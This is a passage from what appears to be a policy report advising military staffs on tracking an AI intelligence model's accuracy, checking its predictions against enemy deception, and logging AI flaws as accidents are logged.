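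The staff should then start a new count. If 13 of the 20 answers were right, the cue's validity in the war is about 65%, though with so few results the true figure could plausibly be from 43% to 82%. Adding the exercise's 72 right answers out of 74 would raise the estimate to 90%, but those answers came from conditions that no longer exist. The staff should also start a new count when they switch to a new version of the model.

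Keeping a separate count for each subject is even more important under deception, because an enemy may lie only about river crossings while the model does well on everything else. Assessments of the enemy's intentions are the hardest to score, but a staff can ask the model what should happen if its assessment is right. For example, if the assessment is that the enemy will cross in the north, the model might predict that fuel will reach the northern wood by Thursday. The staff can check that prediction on Thursday, even if it never becomes clear whether the assessment itself was right.

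An enemy can also stage a confirmation, so staff should count an outcome as confirmed only after a check such as sending a patrol to touch the plywood of the dummy bridges, not after seeing a second photograph of them. Even good confirmations may come too late if the enemy plans to deceive the staff only once, so the log can't replace checking before the largest decisions.

CSET recommends that units appoint an officer to record AI flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already record accidents. One headquarters could then use these records to warn the others before they make the same mistake. Patriot crews in 2003 got no such warning, although the Army's tests had already shown the software misclassifying aircraft. The warnings also need protection, because an enemy who obtained a list of the cues a force has stopped trusting could infer which ones it still trusts.
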